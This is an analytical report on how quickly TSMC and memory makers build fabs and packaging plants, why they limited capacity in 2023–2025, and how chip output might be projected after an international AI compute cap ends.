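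The dates for the packaging plants are the weakest because they come from plans reported in advance. Taipei Times reported the planned May 2024 start at Chiayi when Taiwan's vice premier announced the project. The tool dates for Chiayi and the Innolux factory come from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Up AP7 and AP8 Build-Outs, Targets Doubling SoIC Capacity* (2025), which gave dates that were still several weeks or months away. The dates for the two 2 nm fabs come from TSMC's own timeline, reprinted by SemiWiki, and TSMC said in January 2026 that both had entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025.

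Ground-breaking is a fairer starting point than the decision date for comparing construction speed, because planning times can differ by years. TSMC began planning Fab 20 with the local authorities almost three years before breaking ground, but Fab 22 only four months before. Measured from the start of planning, Fab 20 took about six years and Fab 22 about three and a half, although TSMC started building both in the same month.

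| Plant | Ground-breaking to tool move-in | Tool move-in to volume production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiayi, first plant to open | 15 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| Fab 20 | 17 months | 19–21 months | 36–38 months |
| Fab 22 | 25 months | 11–13 months | 36–38 months |
| Arizona fab 1 | Up to 27 months | At least 15 months | 42–44 months |

Fab 6 took between 29 and 41 months from the start of construction to its opening, depending on when in 2020 the work began.

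The total build times are more reliable than the times for individual stages. Fab 22 received its first tools eight months after Fab 20, yet both reached volume production in the same quarter. Fab 22's tools may have come later because TSMC had designed it for older processes and changed it to 2 nm in August 2023, according to TrendForce. Fab 20 was starting up a process that no factory had yet used in volume, so the production date for both fabs probably depended on when the 2 nm process was ready rather than on construction. A fab using an established process might start production sooner after its tools arrive.

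### Three routes to packaging capacity

TSMC has added packaging capacity by installing tools in its existing plants, converting a factory it bought, and building on new land.

| Route | Example | Clock starts at | Time to tool move-in | Time to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plant | Expansion of 2023 | First report of rush orders | 3–6 months | 4–7 months |
| Bought factory | Innolux | Purchase | 8 months (planned) | 10–17 months (expected) |
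| New site | Chiayi | Public announcement | 17 months (planned) | 27 months |

Expanding inside an existing plant is the fastest way to add capacity, but only while the plant has room. TSMC expected Fab 6 to be able to process more than 1 million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, across several kinds of packaging. TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 was about 14,500 wafers a month, so the 83,000 must be Fab 6's capacity once full of tools. Counting it all from opening day would have greatly overstated capacity. TSMC could also switch Fab 6's space between CoWoS and other kinds of packaging, which helped when demand for one of them jumped.

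The factory in Tainan had made display panels for Innolux, a Taiwanese company that had already closed the production line. TSMC paid NT$17.14 billion ($530.6 million) for the factory, Taipei Times reported. TSMC planned to replace the old display machines with packaging tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Invests 850 Billion KRW to Acquire Innolux Factory Under Foxconn*. Buying a finished building let TSMC avoid the long environmental assessment that a new one needs, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand*.

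If the factory started on time, buying it saved 10 to 17 months compared with building the new site at Chiayi. Its production date comes from forecasts, including TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024), so the saving is less certain than the Chiayi figure.

This route requires a suitable building for sale. Several companies, including Micron, bid for the Innolux factory. More factories may come up for sale because Taiwan's panel makers still run several small production lines that struggle against larger competitors (TrendForce, *Innolux Sells 5.5G Factory in Tainan, Continuing Its Path Toward Transformation*, 2024). Judging from this one purchase, idle chip plants might serve the same purpose after a compute cap if their owners had maintained them.

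Builders at Chiayi found possible archaeological remains and stopped work on the first plant, so TSMC gave priority to the second. TrendForce linked this delay to TSMC's search for other sites, which led to the Innolux purchase. The plant that opened first may therefore be one that TSMC started after May 2024, in which case it took less than 25 months to build.

A new packaging plant may also add little CoWoS capacity at first. TrendForce reported that Chiayi's priority was SoIC, which stacks dies, while the Innolux factory would mainly do CoWoS. A forecast of CoWoS capacity should not count a plant's whole output until it is clear which process the plant runs.

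### Building a plant and ramping up a line

In September 2024, Jun He said that TSMC could build a packaging plant in two years or even 18 months, down from three to five years, according to TrendForce. Fab 6 fits the low end of the older range. Chiayi fits the newer range only if "build" means getting the plant ready for tools, which took about 15 months if TSMC kept to its plans. Production there started after about 25 months, so a forecast of packages after 18 months would have been about seven months too early.

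A year later he said TSMC sometimes had to bring packaging capacity to its peak in one year or even three quarters, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025). That is the time to ramp up a line from its first wafers to full capacity, and it doesn't include building the plant. AI chip designers had cut the time between finishing a design and starting mass production from seven quarters to three, so TSMC had to order tools while it was still developing the packaging process and adjust them later.

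A forecast needs to include both the time before production starts and the ramp-up that follows. Suppose a packaging plant can process 20,000 wafers a month at full capacity, starts production 25 months after ground-breaking, and ramps up steadily over the next nine months. By the end of the third year, it will have processed 90,000 wafers during the ramp and 40,000 afterwards, for a total of 130,000. An analyst who assumed full capacity from the first day of production would expect 220,000, which is 69% too many.

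In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei says a leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. That makes three to five years from the start of construction to full output. He had said in January that TSMC's 2026 capital spending, then $52 billion to $56 billion, would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The spending was mainly meant to add output in 2028 and 2029.

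Until then, TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing buildings. Besides converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, it plans to wind down two old fabs that process smaller wafers and to use their space for leading-edge work. Chip fabs can therefore reuse buildings, as packaging plants can, though an old fab may be too small for a complete modern production line.

### Why fabs take longer

Size explains part of the difference in build times. Chipmakers work in cleanrooms, where filters remove nearly all dust from the air. TSMC is building Fab 22 in phases, and the five in the March 2025 plan have 280,000 square metres of cleanroom, or 56,000 each, about twice the area of a standard logic fab. TSMC expected the site to create more than 20,000 construction jobs. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because packaging plants can be large too. TSMC's Fab 6 has more cleanroom space than all of the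 company's earlier advanced packaging plants combined.

The process matters at least as much. A fab makes a chip layer by layer, repeating lithography, etching and other steps many times, and all the machines must work to very fine tolerances before the fab can finish one wafer. An interposer has fewer layers and much coarser wiring. Fab machines are also harder to get. Fabs depend mostly on large international suppliers, and only ASML makes the EUV machines they need. Taiwanese companies can supply more of the packaging tools, which makes it easier for TSMC to change an order or get help with a machine.

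Permits can delay either kind of plant. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to start building its fourth Arizona fab and its first packaging plant there. At Kaohsiung it obtained approvals well before it needed them. The fourth and fifth phases passed their environmental assessments in March 2025, when builders were just starting on the structure of the third. A forecast that starts at ground-breaking leaves out the time spent getting permits, which is reasonable for a company that already has approved land but not for one that still has to get it.

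Fabs also need specialists to install the machines, and TSMC ran short of them in Arizona. It had started construction there in April 2021 on what its chairman, Mark Liu, called an "aggressive schedule", according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. By July 2023, the shortage had led TSMC to delay the start of production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and Quartz cited a Nikkei Asia report that more than 500 people would go.

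The fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024 after all. TSMC seems to have resolved the shortage of installers faster than it expected, probably because it could bring in people who had done the same work in Taiwan. The fab still took about six months longer than Fab 20 and Fab 22, even though its process was already established and theirs was new. One American fab is not enough to tell how much of that gap came from the shortage and how much from permits, local suppliers or other differences.

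TSMC expects to do better with its next fabs in Arizona. Wei said in April 2026 that the company had learned a lot there and was much more confident than a year earlier. If a compute cap had kept fabs closed for years, many experienced installers might have retired or changed jobs, and a chipmaker might have no busy fabs elsewhere to borrow replacements from. This is an inference from the Arizona case, and a shorter cap might do much less damage.

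### Twenty-five plants in 2026

In September 2026 Cliff Hou said that TSMC was building 25 fabs and packaging plants that year, 13 of them in Taiwan, compared with five or six a year in the past. Taipei Times described this as a fivefold acceleration, but the two numbers probably measure different things. The 25 seems to be the number of plants under construction, while five or six is the number TSMC used to build each year. At a steady pace,

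plants under construction = plants started per year × years to build each one

If a fab takes two to three years to build, as Wei says, starting five or six plants a year would keep 10 to 18 under construction at any time. Twenty-five is 1.4 to 2.5 times as many, which is a large increase but much less than fivefold.

Other counts support the smaller increase. TSMC built an average of three plants a year from 2017 to 2020 and five from 2021 to 2024, and it planned nine for 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). If each plant takes two to three years to build, nine a year would keep 18 to 27 under construction. TSMC already had 24 under construction in 2025, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. TVBS News reported that the pace of building in 2025 and 2026 was twice the average of the previous seven years.

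Some of the 25 may not have been under construction. In July, TSMC said it was building 13 plants in Taiwan "over the next several years". If these are the same 13, Hou's total includes plants that builders will start later. The plants also vary in size and purpose, so their number is a poor measure of the capacity they will add.

It is harder to tell whether so many projects slow one another down as they compete for builders, installers, tools and electricity. If TSMC's crews can equip nine plants a year and 25 buildings become ready at the same time, the crews would need 2.8 years to equip them all, even if every building had gone up on schedule. If the same buildings became ready evenly over three years, the crews could keep pace. After a cap collapsed, many buildings would probably become ready at about the same time, since many companies would start building at once. This is an inference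 from a simple calculation.

There are some signs of strain. The chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese chip substrate maker, said at the event where Hou spoke that the industry depended on small and medium-sized Japanese suppliers that were short of capacity themselves. TweakTown reported labour shortages and high staff turnover at TSMC. When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 whether a lack of engineers was holding back expansion, he talked only about construction times. On the same call, he said he worried whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for new plants.

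But TSMC's most urgent projects have been speeding up. It moved tools into Fab 22 more than six months early, brought forward tool move-in at Chiayi by about four months, and advanced the start of production at its second Arizona fab. It is also ramping up 2 nm production in five fab phases during the first year, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026). These cases suggest TSMC could run many projects at once without delaying its most urgent ones. It may have delayed less urgent projects to do this. TrendForce reported that cleanroom work on the third Arizona fab was unlikely to begin before mid-2026, although that fab may simply have had a lower priority. Plants begun in 2026 will provide a better test around 2028 and 2029, when they are due to open.

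### Announced dates and unfinished plants

Announced dates are often wrong, and not always in the same direction.

| Event | Forecast made | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tools at Fab 22 | Before November 2024 | Q3 2025 | November 2024 |
| Volume production at Fab 22 | November 2024 | First half of 2026 | Q4 2025 |
| Volume production of 2 nm chips | About March 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
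| Volume production at Arizona fab 1 | July 2023 | 2025 | Q4 2024 |

The second forecast appeared in Taiwan News and the third in Clarke's *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production*. Three of the four dates were too late and one was too early, so adding a fixed delay to every announced date would have made most of these forecasts worse. A range of a few months on either side of the announced date is safer. TSMC is an experienced builder and was hurrying during these years, so its record may not apply to other companies.

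Measuring build time from the announcement date can also be misleading. In April 2026 TSMC announced a new 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, only 9 to 14 months later. Wei said on the same call that a fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC must have done much of the work before the announcement.

News reports sometimes attach a milestone to the wrong plant. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that equipment installation at the third Arizona fab would begin later that year. On TSMC's call, Wei had said this about the second fab. Construction of the third had only recently started. AEI reported that the second phase of Fab 22 would enter production in the second half of 2025. TSMC had given that date for its 2 nm process in general, and the second phase had only just got its roof.

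Reports can also describe a plant as further along than it is. In spring 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* listed the second Arizona fab as "equipping", but TSMC said the following January that it would move tools in during 2026. Some capacity figures also look doubtful. Digital Watch gives the Innolux factory nine times the capacity of Fab 6. Using TSMC's estimate for Fab 6, that would be about 750,000 wafers a month, more than ten times TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. The comparison may originally have been about floor space.

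A list of finished plants also makes construction look faster than it is, because it leaves out plants that are late or cancelled (survivorship bias). The two accounts of Chiayi from July 2026 show how this can happen. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* says that the first two plants both began mass production in June. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, report that one was in production and the other was still preparing to start.

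If Qin and Yang are right, and the unfinished plant is the one where builders found the remains, it had already taken about 26 months from its planned ground-breaking. An analyst should record it as "more than 26 months" instead of leaving it out. The average for Chiayi is 25 months with only the finished plant, but it would be 28.5 months if the unfinished one eventually took 32.

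## Separating what suppliers could not build from what they chose not to build

Construction times limit how soon a new plant can open, but companies also decide how many plants to start. If suppliers held back between 2023 and 2025 because they feared a glut, supply could have grown faster than it did. TSMC seems to have limited its fabs out of caution more than its packaging lines. Because fabs take years to build, the effect on wafer supply appeared mostly in 2026.

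### Why a supplier builds less than it could

A production line costs a great deal before it makes anything, and its owner earns the money back over several years. TSMC appears to write off its tools over about five years, judging by Mark Liu's remarks on the company's July 2023 call.

Suppose a production line costs $10 billion (all figures here are invented). While demand lasts, the line earns the supplier $3 billion a year after running costs, and the designer who buys its output earns $9 billion a year from the extra chips. Demand could last either five years or only one.

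| Outcome | Supplier | Designer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand lasts five years | +$5 billion | +$45 billion | +$50 billion |
| Demand ends after one year | −$7 billion | +$9 billion | +$2 billion |
| Average at even odds | −$1 billion | +$27 billion | +$26 billion |

At even odds the supplier expects a loss and should not build, even though the two companies together come out ahead in both cases. The supplier should build only if the chance that demand lasts is at least

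loss if demand ends / (loss if demand ends + gain if demand lasts) = 7 / (7 + 5) = 58%

This leaves out interest, tax, the resale value of the tools, and the damage spare capacity can do to the supplier's existing business, since customers can bargain for lower prices. If the supplier already owns ten such lines, and a glut costs it $0.1 billion per line each year for the remaining four years, its loss rises to $11 billion and the required chance to 69%.

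TSMC's position in 2023 was similar. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, noted that TSMC sold some AI chips for a few hundred dollars while its customers resold them for tens of thousands. C. C. Wei replied that he used to joke with a customer about selling him a chip for a few hundred dollars and buying it back for $200,000, presumably inside a complete server.

TSMC has since kept more of the gain. Its gross margin rose from 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023 to 67.7% three years later. A supplier with higher profits needs less certainty before it builds. If the line in the example earned $4 billion a year instead of $3 billion, the required chance would fall from 58% to 38%.

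Fear of a glut should hold back fabs more than packaging lines. In 2023 new packaging tools could be working within months, so TSMC mainly had to judge demand for the next year or two. A fab takes two to three years to build, so its owner has to guess demand from about the third year to the eighth.

### TSMC's capital spending

TSMC had already raised its capital spending from $10 billion a year to $36 billion in 2022, before the surge in AI demand. In July 2023, two months after Nvidia's surprise forecast, it was aiming to spend close to $32 billion that year. It seems to have spent even less, since the $101 billion total it later gave for 2023 to 2025 leaves about $30 billion for 2023.

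| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36 billion | |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | 34–36% (expected) |

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in July 2023 that spending would begin to "level off" as the company earned returns on its earlier investments. He said he meant slower increases, but spending then fell slightly in 2024. TSMC also expected to spend a smaller share of its revenue on plants over the next several years and to move towards steadily rising dividends.

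TSMC seems to have dropped that caution in its 2026 budget. It set the budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January and had raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion by July. It spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters, almost as much as in all of 2024. In October it left the budget unchanged while raising its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

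However, spending has hardly changed as a share of revenue since 2024. Even the January budget was about 34% of the revenue TSMC then expected. TSMC says it plans capacity from its own assessment of long-term demand, so the steady share may be a coincidence. But during a shortage a company can sell only what it can make, so if its budget grows in step with sales, its capacity will be slow to catch up with demand.

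Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity. TSMC attributed the July spending increase to both growing demand and higher tool prices, so the extra money bought less equipment than it would have a few years earlier. Announced totals are even less reliable. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but Wei said the schedule for the latest $100 billion would depend on the market, so TSMC can still slow down if demand weakens.

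### How far TSMC underestimated AI demand

A supplier can also build too little because its forecast is too low. In July 2023, TSMC expected server AI processors to grow from 6% of its revenue to a low-teens percentage within five years. Two years later, in 2025, AI accelerators reached a high-teens percentage. The comparison is approximate because only the 2023 category included CPUs that run AI models.

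Comparing dollars measures the error better, because TSMC's total revenue also grew quickly. Six per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2023 was $0.94 billion, or about $3.8 billion a year. At the forecast growth rate of nearly 50% a year, that would have grown to about $8.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was about $21 billion to $23 billion, roughly two and a half times as much.

The forecast was also hard to reconcile with TSMC's other targets. Five years of 50% growth would multiply AI revenue by 7.6. If total revenue grew by 15% to 20% a year, TSMC's long-term target at the time, AI's share would have reached 18% to 23%. For that share to be in the low teens, total revenue would have had to grow by 27% to 31% a year. That was possible after a slump, and Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs calculated on the call that TSMC's target already implied growth of more than 25% a year for the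 next two years. Still, an analyst who used only the low-teens figure would have been relying on the more cautious half of the forecast.

TSMC said in 2023 that its long-term spending plans already included some AI demand. If those plans relied on this forecast, TSMC would have built too little even without fearing a glut. By January 2026 it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In July Wei said the outlook had strengthened further, but he gave no new number.

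### Wei's answers on overbuilding

On the July 2023 call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how TSMC could tell whether demand was real when customers were booking capacity in an "arms race". Liu said that nobody could extrapolate the short-term frenzy to the long term, and Wei agreed. TSMC estimated AI demand by assuming that AI chips would make up a certain share of data-centre processors, and Liu said it had not yet tested this model against real data. When Laura Chen of Citi later asked whether TSMC might have too much packaging capacity after 2024, Wei replied that overcapacity was "not today's concern".

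The two answers make sense together because packaging was a small part of TSMC's spending. Leading-edge processes took 70% to 80% of the 2023 budget, while packaging probably took less than 10%, or under $3 billion. TSMC could have doubled its packaging budget and lost relatively little if demand had collapsed.

TSMC's growth plans show the same difference. At a company symposium in 2026, it projected that its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity would grow about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs. That is a threefold increase, while TSMC's figure for CoWoS packaging implies a nearly nineteenfold one. Packaging started from a much smaller base, though, and Wei said in July that the wafer figure was now higher.

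In January 2026, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei about fears of an AI bubble. Wei said he was "also very nervous", and that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the large cloud companies that buy from them. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". He said of TSMC's new growth forecast, "We used to be conservative, you know that." He said he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

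By July 2026 Wei expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, but he was not sure whether it would dip before then. A dip in 2028 or 2029 would be especially costly for TSMC because many of the plants it is now paying for are due to open then.

These answers are good evidence that TSMC considered the risk of a glut when it set its budgets. They are weaker evidence of how much it held back, since a chief executive has reason to sound careful when investors are worried about a bubble.

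### Memory makers after the glut

Memory makers had a more recent reason for caution. Demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022, memory prices collapsed, and all three large producers lost money on memory in 2023. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung announced production cuts in April 2023. Demand for HBM therefore began to surge while its suppliers were cutting investment or production.

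Memory makers still expanded HBM quickly, largely by converting ordinary DRAM lines. Conversion costs less than a new fab and risks less if HBM demand disappears. But it adds no DRAM wafers, so it left less capacity for ordinary memory. Most new fabs will not add much output until 2027 or later. The companies' caution in 2022 and 2023 probably limited total memory supply in 2026 more than it limited HBM supply in 2024.

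Memory makers have a stronger reason to wait than TSMC does, because they fear falling prices. At the 86% gross margin that Wei said he envied, memory that sells for $100 costs $14 to make and earns $86. If all producers raise output by 10% and the price falls by 8%, they sell $101.20 worth of memory that cost $15.40 to make. They earn $85.80, slightly less than before, even without counting any loss on spare equipment.

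If a producer with a third of the market expands alone by 10%, it adds only about 3% to world supply and probably earns more. Each of the three companies therefore has a reason to expand during a shortage, even though all of them would lose if they expanded too far. Producers that remember the last glut can hold back for a while, but high prices eventually lead them to expand again, as SK Hynix's new fabs suggest.

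SK Hynix is limiting its risk by putting up buildings early and buying equipment only as demand requires. Equipment is usually the larger cost, while construction takes longer, so this plan saves time without committing all the money.

Caution limited HBM supply, but so did Samsung's long wait for Nvidia's approval and Micron's inexperience. Neither company could have solved its problem quickly just by spending more.

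### Prepayments, long contracts and plants built by customers

Customers can persuade a supplier to build by taking on some of its risk. In the payoff example, suppose the designer contracts to buy half of the line's output for all five years, whatever happens to demand. If demand ends after one year, the supplier still earns $1.5 billion in each of the other four. Its loss shrinks from $7 billion to $1 billion, and it should build if demand has at least a 17% chance of lasting. The designer still gains $3 billion in the bad case, so both sides have reason to sign.

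A refundable prepayment helps a supplier less than a binding contract does. The supplier can use the cash to buy equipment but still loses money if orders disappear. Analysts therefore need to know whether a prepayment is refundable and whether the contract fixes a quantity, a price or both.

Buyers have sought longer contracts as memory has become scarcer. In October 2026, 권 and 박 reported that some of SK Hynix's customers wanted contracts of more than five years, and 권 reported that Samsung was negotiating long-term deals with ten more customers. If demand fell, SK Hynix would still bear the first losses on much of the capacity that its signed contracts do not cover.

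A customer could go further and pay for the plant itself. Elon Musk plans a chip plant in Texas called Terafab, and Wei said in October that TSMC was evaluating a collaboration, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wallstreetcn reports that Wei told analysts that several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to run any such plant. If Musk's companies paid for the building and tools, TSMC would risk little money but would still have to provide engineers, who might otherwise work on its own fabs.

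TSMC does not finance its customers or invest in them to support demand, although some of its customers do this for the companies that buy their chips. When a chip designer lends a buyer money to purchase its chips, orders can look stronger than the buyer's business justifies. By staying out of these deals, TSMC avoids losing both a loan and the orders that the loan paid for.

After a compute cap collapsed, suppliers would also have to consider whether governments might bring it back. If there were an 80% chance that customers would want chips for five years, and a 70% chance that no new cap would stop them from buying, the combined chance would be 56%. That is just below the 58% the supplier in the example needs, so it would not build. A long contract could solve this problem, but only if customers still had to pay when a new cap made the chips unusable. This is an inference, since nobody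 has negotiated such a contract.

### Telling caution from physical limits

Critics can argue that TSMC's caution left the AI industry short of chips. Cloud companies told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that they had begun arranging electricity five or six years earlier. TSMC also benefited from scarcity. Huang credited its high profits partly to busy fabs, which he attributed to strong demand and a "disciplined approach to capacity planning". *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw the October 2026 call as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

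The defence of TSMC is that it made a reasonable bet given what it knew. In mid-2023, AI was still a small part of its business and many leading-edge lines stood partly idle, so building more fabs because of a few months of orders would have been a large gamble. TSMC also faced slow deliveries of packaging tools and a shortage of skilled workers in Arizona, which more money could not have solved immediately.

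The best evidence that TSMC could have built more fab capacity is that its capital spending fell from $36 billion in 2022 to less than $31 billion in each of the next two years. It could probably have kept spending at the 2022 level. It also had the money. Its cash and marketable securities rose from $48 billion in mid-2023 to $98 billion at the end of 2025, an increase larger than its entire capital spending for 2025.

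The fall in ASML's EUV machine sales from 2023 to 2024 is weak evidence for this view, because much of the drop came from how ASML dates its sales.

The acceleration in 2026 is better evidence. TSMC's 2026 budget is about twice what it spent in 2024. Even if tool prices rose 10% in between, it would be buying almost 1.9 times as much. If strict physical limits had held back construction and equipment in 2024, they would have had to loosen very quickly to allow this. They may have loosened somewhat, since toolmakers also expanded. Much of the 2026 money also pays for plants that will open years later. The increase therefore shows that TSMC could have started more projects in 2024, but not that it could have doubled output.

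A rough estimate of the lost wafer output assumes that extra capacity is proportional to extra spending:

extra capacity = capacity added × (possible spending / actual spending − 1)

TSMC spent about $60 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined. World output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers averaged 319,000 per month in 2025, about 111,000 more than in 2024. The table applies the formula to that increase.

| Yearly spending in 2023 and 2024 | Extra spending | Extra wafers per month | Share of 2025 output |
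|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion, as in 2022 | 20% | 22,000 | 7% |
| $41 billion, as in 2025 | 36% | 40,000 | 13% |

These figures are probably too high for 2025, because some of that year's growth came from refilling idle lines and because new fabs would have taken longer to open. The extra wafers would also have been of little use to AI chip designers while packaging and memory were scarcer than wafers, but they would have helped in 2026. In July of that year, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for 3 nm and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". Two years of the extra additions in the table would equal only 14% to 25% of 2025 output. TSMC's caution may therefore explain a good part of the wafer shortage, but closing the gap would have taken far more than keeping spending at its 2022 level.

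In packaging, tools were a more important limit. Even there, TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 was almost twice the highest figure in the first reports of its plans, so a forecaster should not treat a supplier's plan as its physical maximum.

Physical limits have become more important as spending has grown. In July 2026 Wei said testing machines were in short supply, and in October TSMC described tool supply generally as tight. TSMC said in July that it expected no bottlenecks, but its plans already took into account what toolmakers could deliver, so the statement does not show that it could have expanded much faster.

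The fall in AI shares that autumn made the risk of a glut easier to see. Focus Taiwan reported that on the day of TSMC's October call, Taiwan's main share index had its sixth-largest point drop, led by technology companies. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off.

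Demand for the chips TSMC could have made was real, so falling share prices do not show that it was right to spend less in 2023 and 2024. They do make it harder for some customers to raise money, and a long contract protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. In October TSMC said it was planning prudently for 2027, while analysts expected it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion that year. If TSMC sets a much lower budget while toolmakers still have machines to sell, that will be strong evidence that fear of a glut is again limiting supply.

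## Projecting chip output after a compute cap collapses

The growth rates and delays of 2023 to 2026 come from an industry that was already running when demand rose. When a compute cap ends, the industry might be running at full capacity, idle or partly dismantled. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the industry's condition before applying any growth rate. All projections below are inferred from commercial data.

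A simple projection needs four inputs:

- K0, the monthly output that the industry can manage on the day the cap ends
- L, the number of months before the first extra chips appear
- g, the yearly multiple by which output grows after that
- the binding stage, since packaging, memory and logic wafers may each have a different K0, L and g

### What different caps would leave running

A compute cap can limit how chips are used or how many are made. Under a cap on use, customers could keep buying chips to run existing models, so K0 could be close to full output. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan's chip rules are meant to let both governments know where all the chips are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This tracking would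 not by itself slow chip production.

A cap on use can still reduce K0 if it lowers demand for chips. Under Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If that happened often, customers would order fewer new chips, and factories might close production lines that the treaty allowed them to run.

Production caps are less common in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found production caps in only two. One of the two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would have governments give their chipmakers yearly quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Governments could change the quotas as stockpiles grew or shrank. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose its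 licence and its access to lithography machines.

The other is MIRI's draft. Its Article VI would halt production at any plant inspectors could not monitor. Its optional limit on yearly output would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. If inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling at all, Scher and colleagues suggest banning new AI chips.

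The replacement rule gives an estimate of K0. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a chip lasts four years, owners would need to replace about 5 million a year, which is about a fifth of the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship in 2027. The figure would be 6.7 million if chips lasted three years and 4 million if they lasted five. The allowed output would also be higher if the treaty started later, because there would be more chips to replace.

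A production cap that cut the four largest AI chip designers' output by four-fifths in 2025 would have idled about 70% of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity but only 8% to 10% of leading-edge wafer capacity, based on the designers' shares of each that year. Packaging and memory would therefore probably limit chip output again after a cap ended.

| Type of cap | Likely K0 | What has to happen before output grows |
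|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Close to full output | Factories add new lines |
| Production for replacement only | About a fifth of full output | Owners restart idle lines |
| Production ban, with plants maintained | Close to zero | Owners restart idle lines and refill the supply of memory |
| Plants dismantled | Zero | Companies build and equip new plants |

The last row describes a real proposal from the essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which calls for getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them.

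Idle lines should be projected separately because their owners can restart them faster than anyone can build new ones. Suppose a cap has left 10,000 CoWoS wafers per month of capacity running and another 60,000 idle but in good condition. If the owner starts reopening lines after three months and restores 5,000 wafers per month of capacity every month, the total returns to 70,000 in month 15. The restart rate is invented, but the example shows why an inspector should record the condition of closed plants as well as the output of open ones.

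Article VI may have a gap. The duty to monitor an AI chip plant ends once the treaty's technical body has supervised the plant's conversion to other products. If the owner could quickly convert it back, the plant would be part of K0 but missing from the inspectors' records. The draft does cover plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips, so whether converted plants are still monitored would depend largely on how inspectors read those words.

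K0 also depends on who leaves the agreement. If the whole agreement collapses, the starting point is the world's remaining capacity. If one country leaves and the others stay, the starting point is only what that country can make at home with the machines and materials it already has. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

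For the same reason, MIRI's draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each equipment sale unanimously. The council would consider, among other things, the risk that the buyer would leave the treaty. A factory can keep making chips for a country long after that country leaves, whereas a chip is useful for only a few years.

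### A projection from constant capacity

The simplest model keeps output at K0 for L months and then lets it grow by the same multiple every year. After t months, monthly output is

K(t) = K0 while t is no more than L

K(t) = K0 × g^((t − L) / 12) after that

Total output over T months, where T is longer than L, is

K0 × [L + 12 × (g^((T − L) / 12) − 1) / ln g]

If L = 9 and g = 2.2, which are close to TSMC's packaging record, then after 24 months output has been growing for 15 months, or 1.25 years. Monthly output is then 2.2^1.25 times K0, or about 2.7 times K0.

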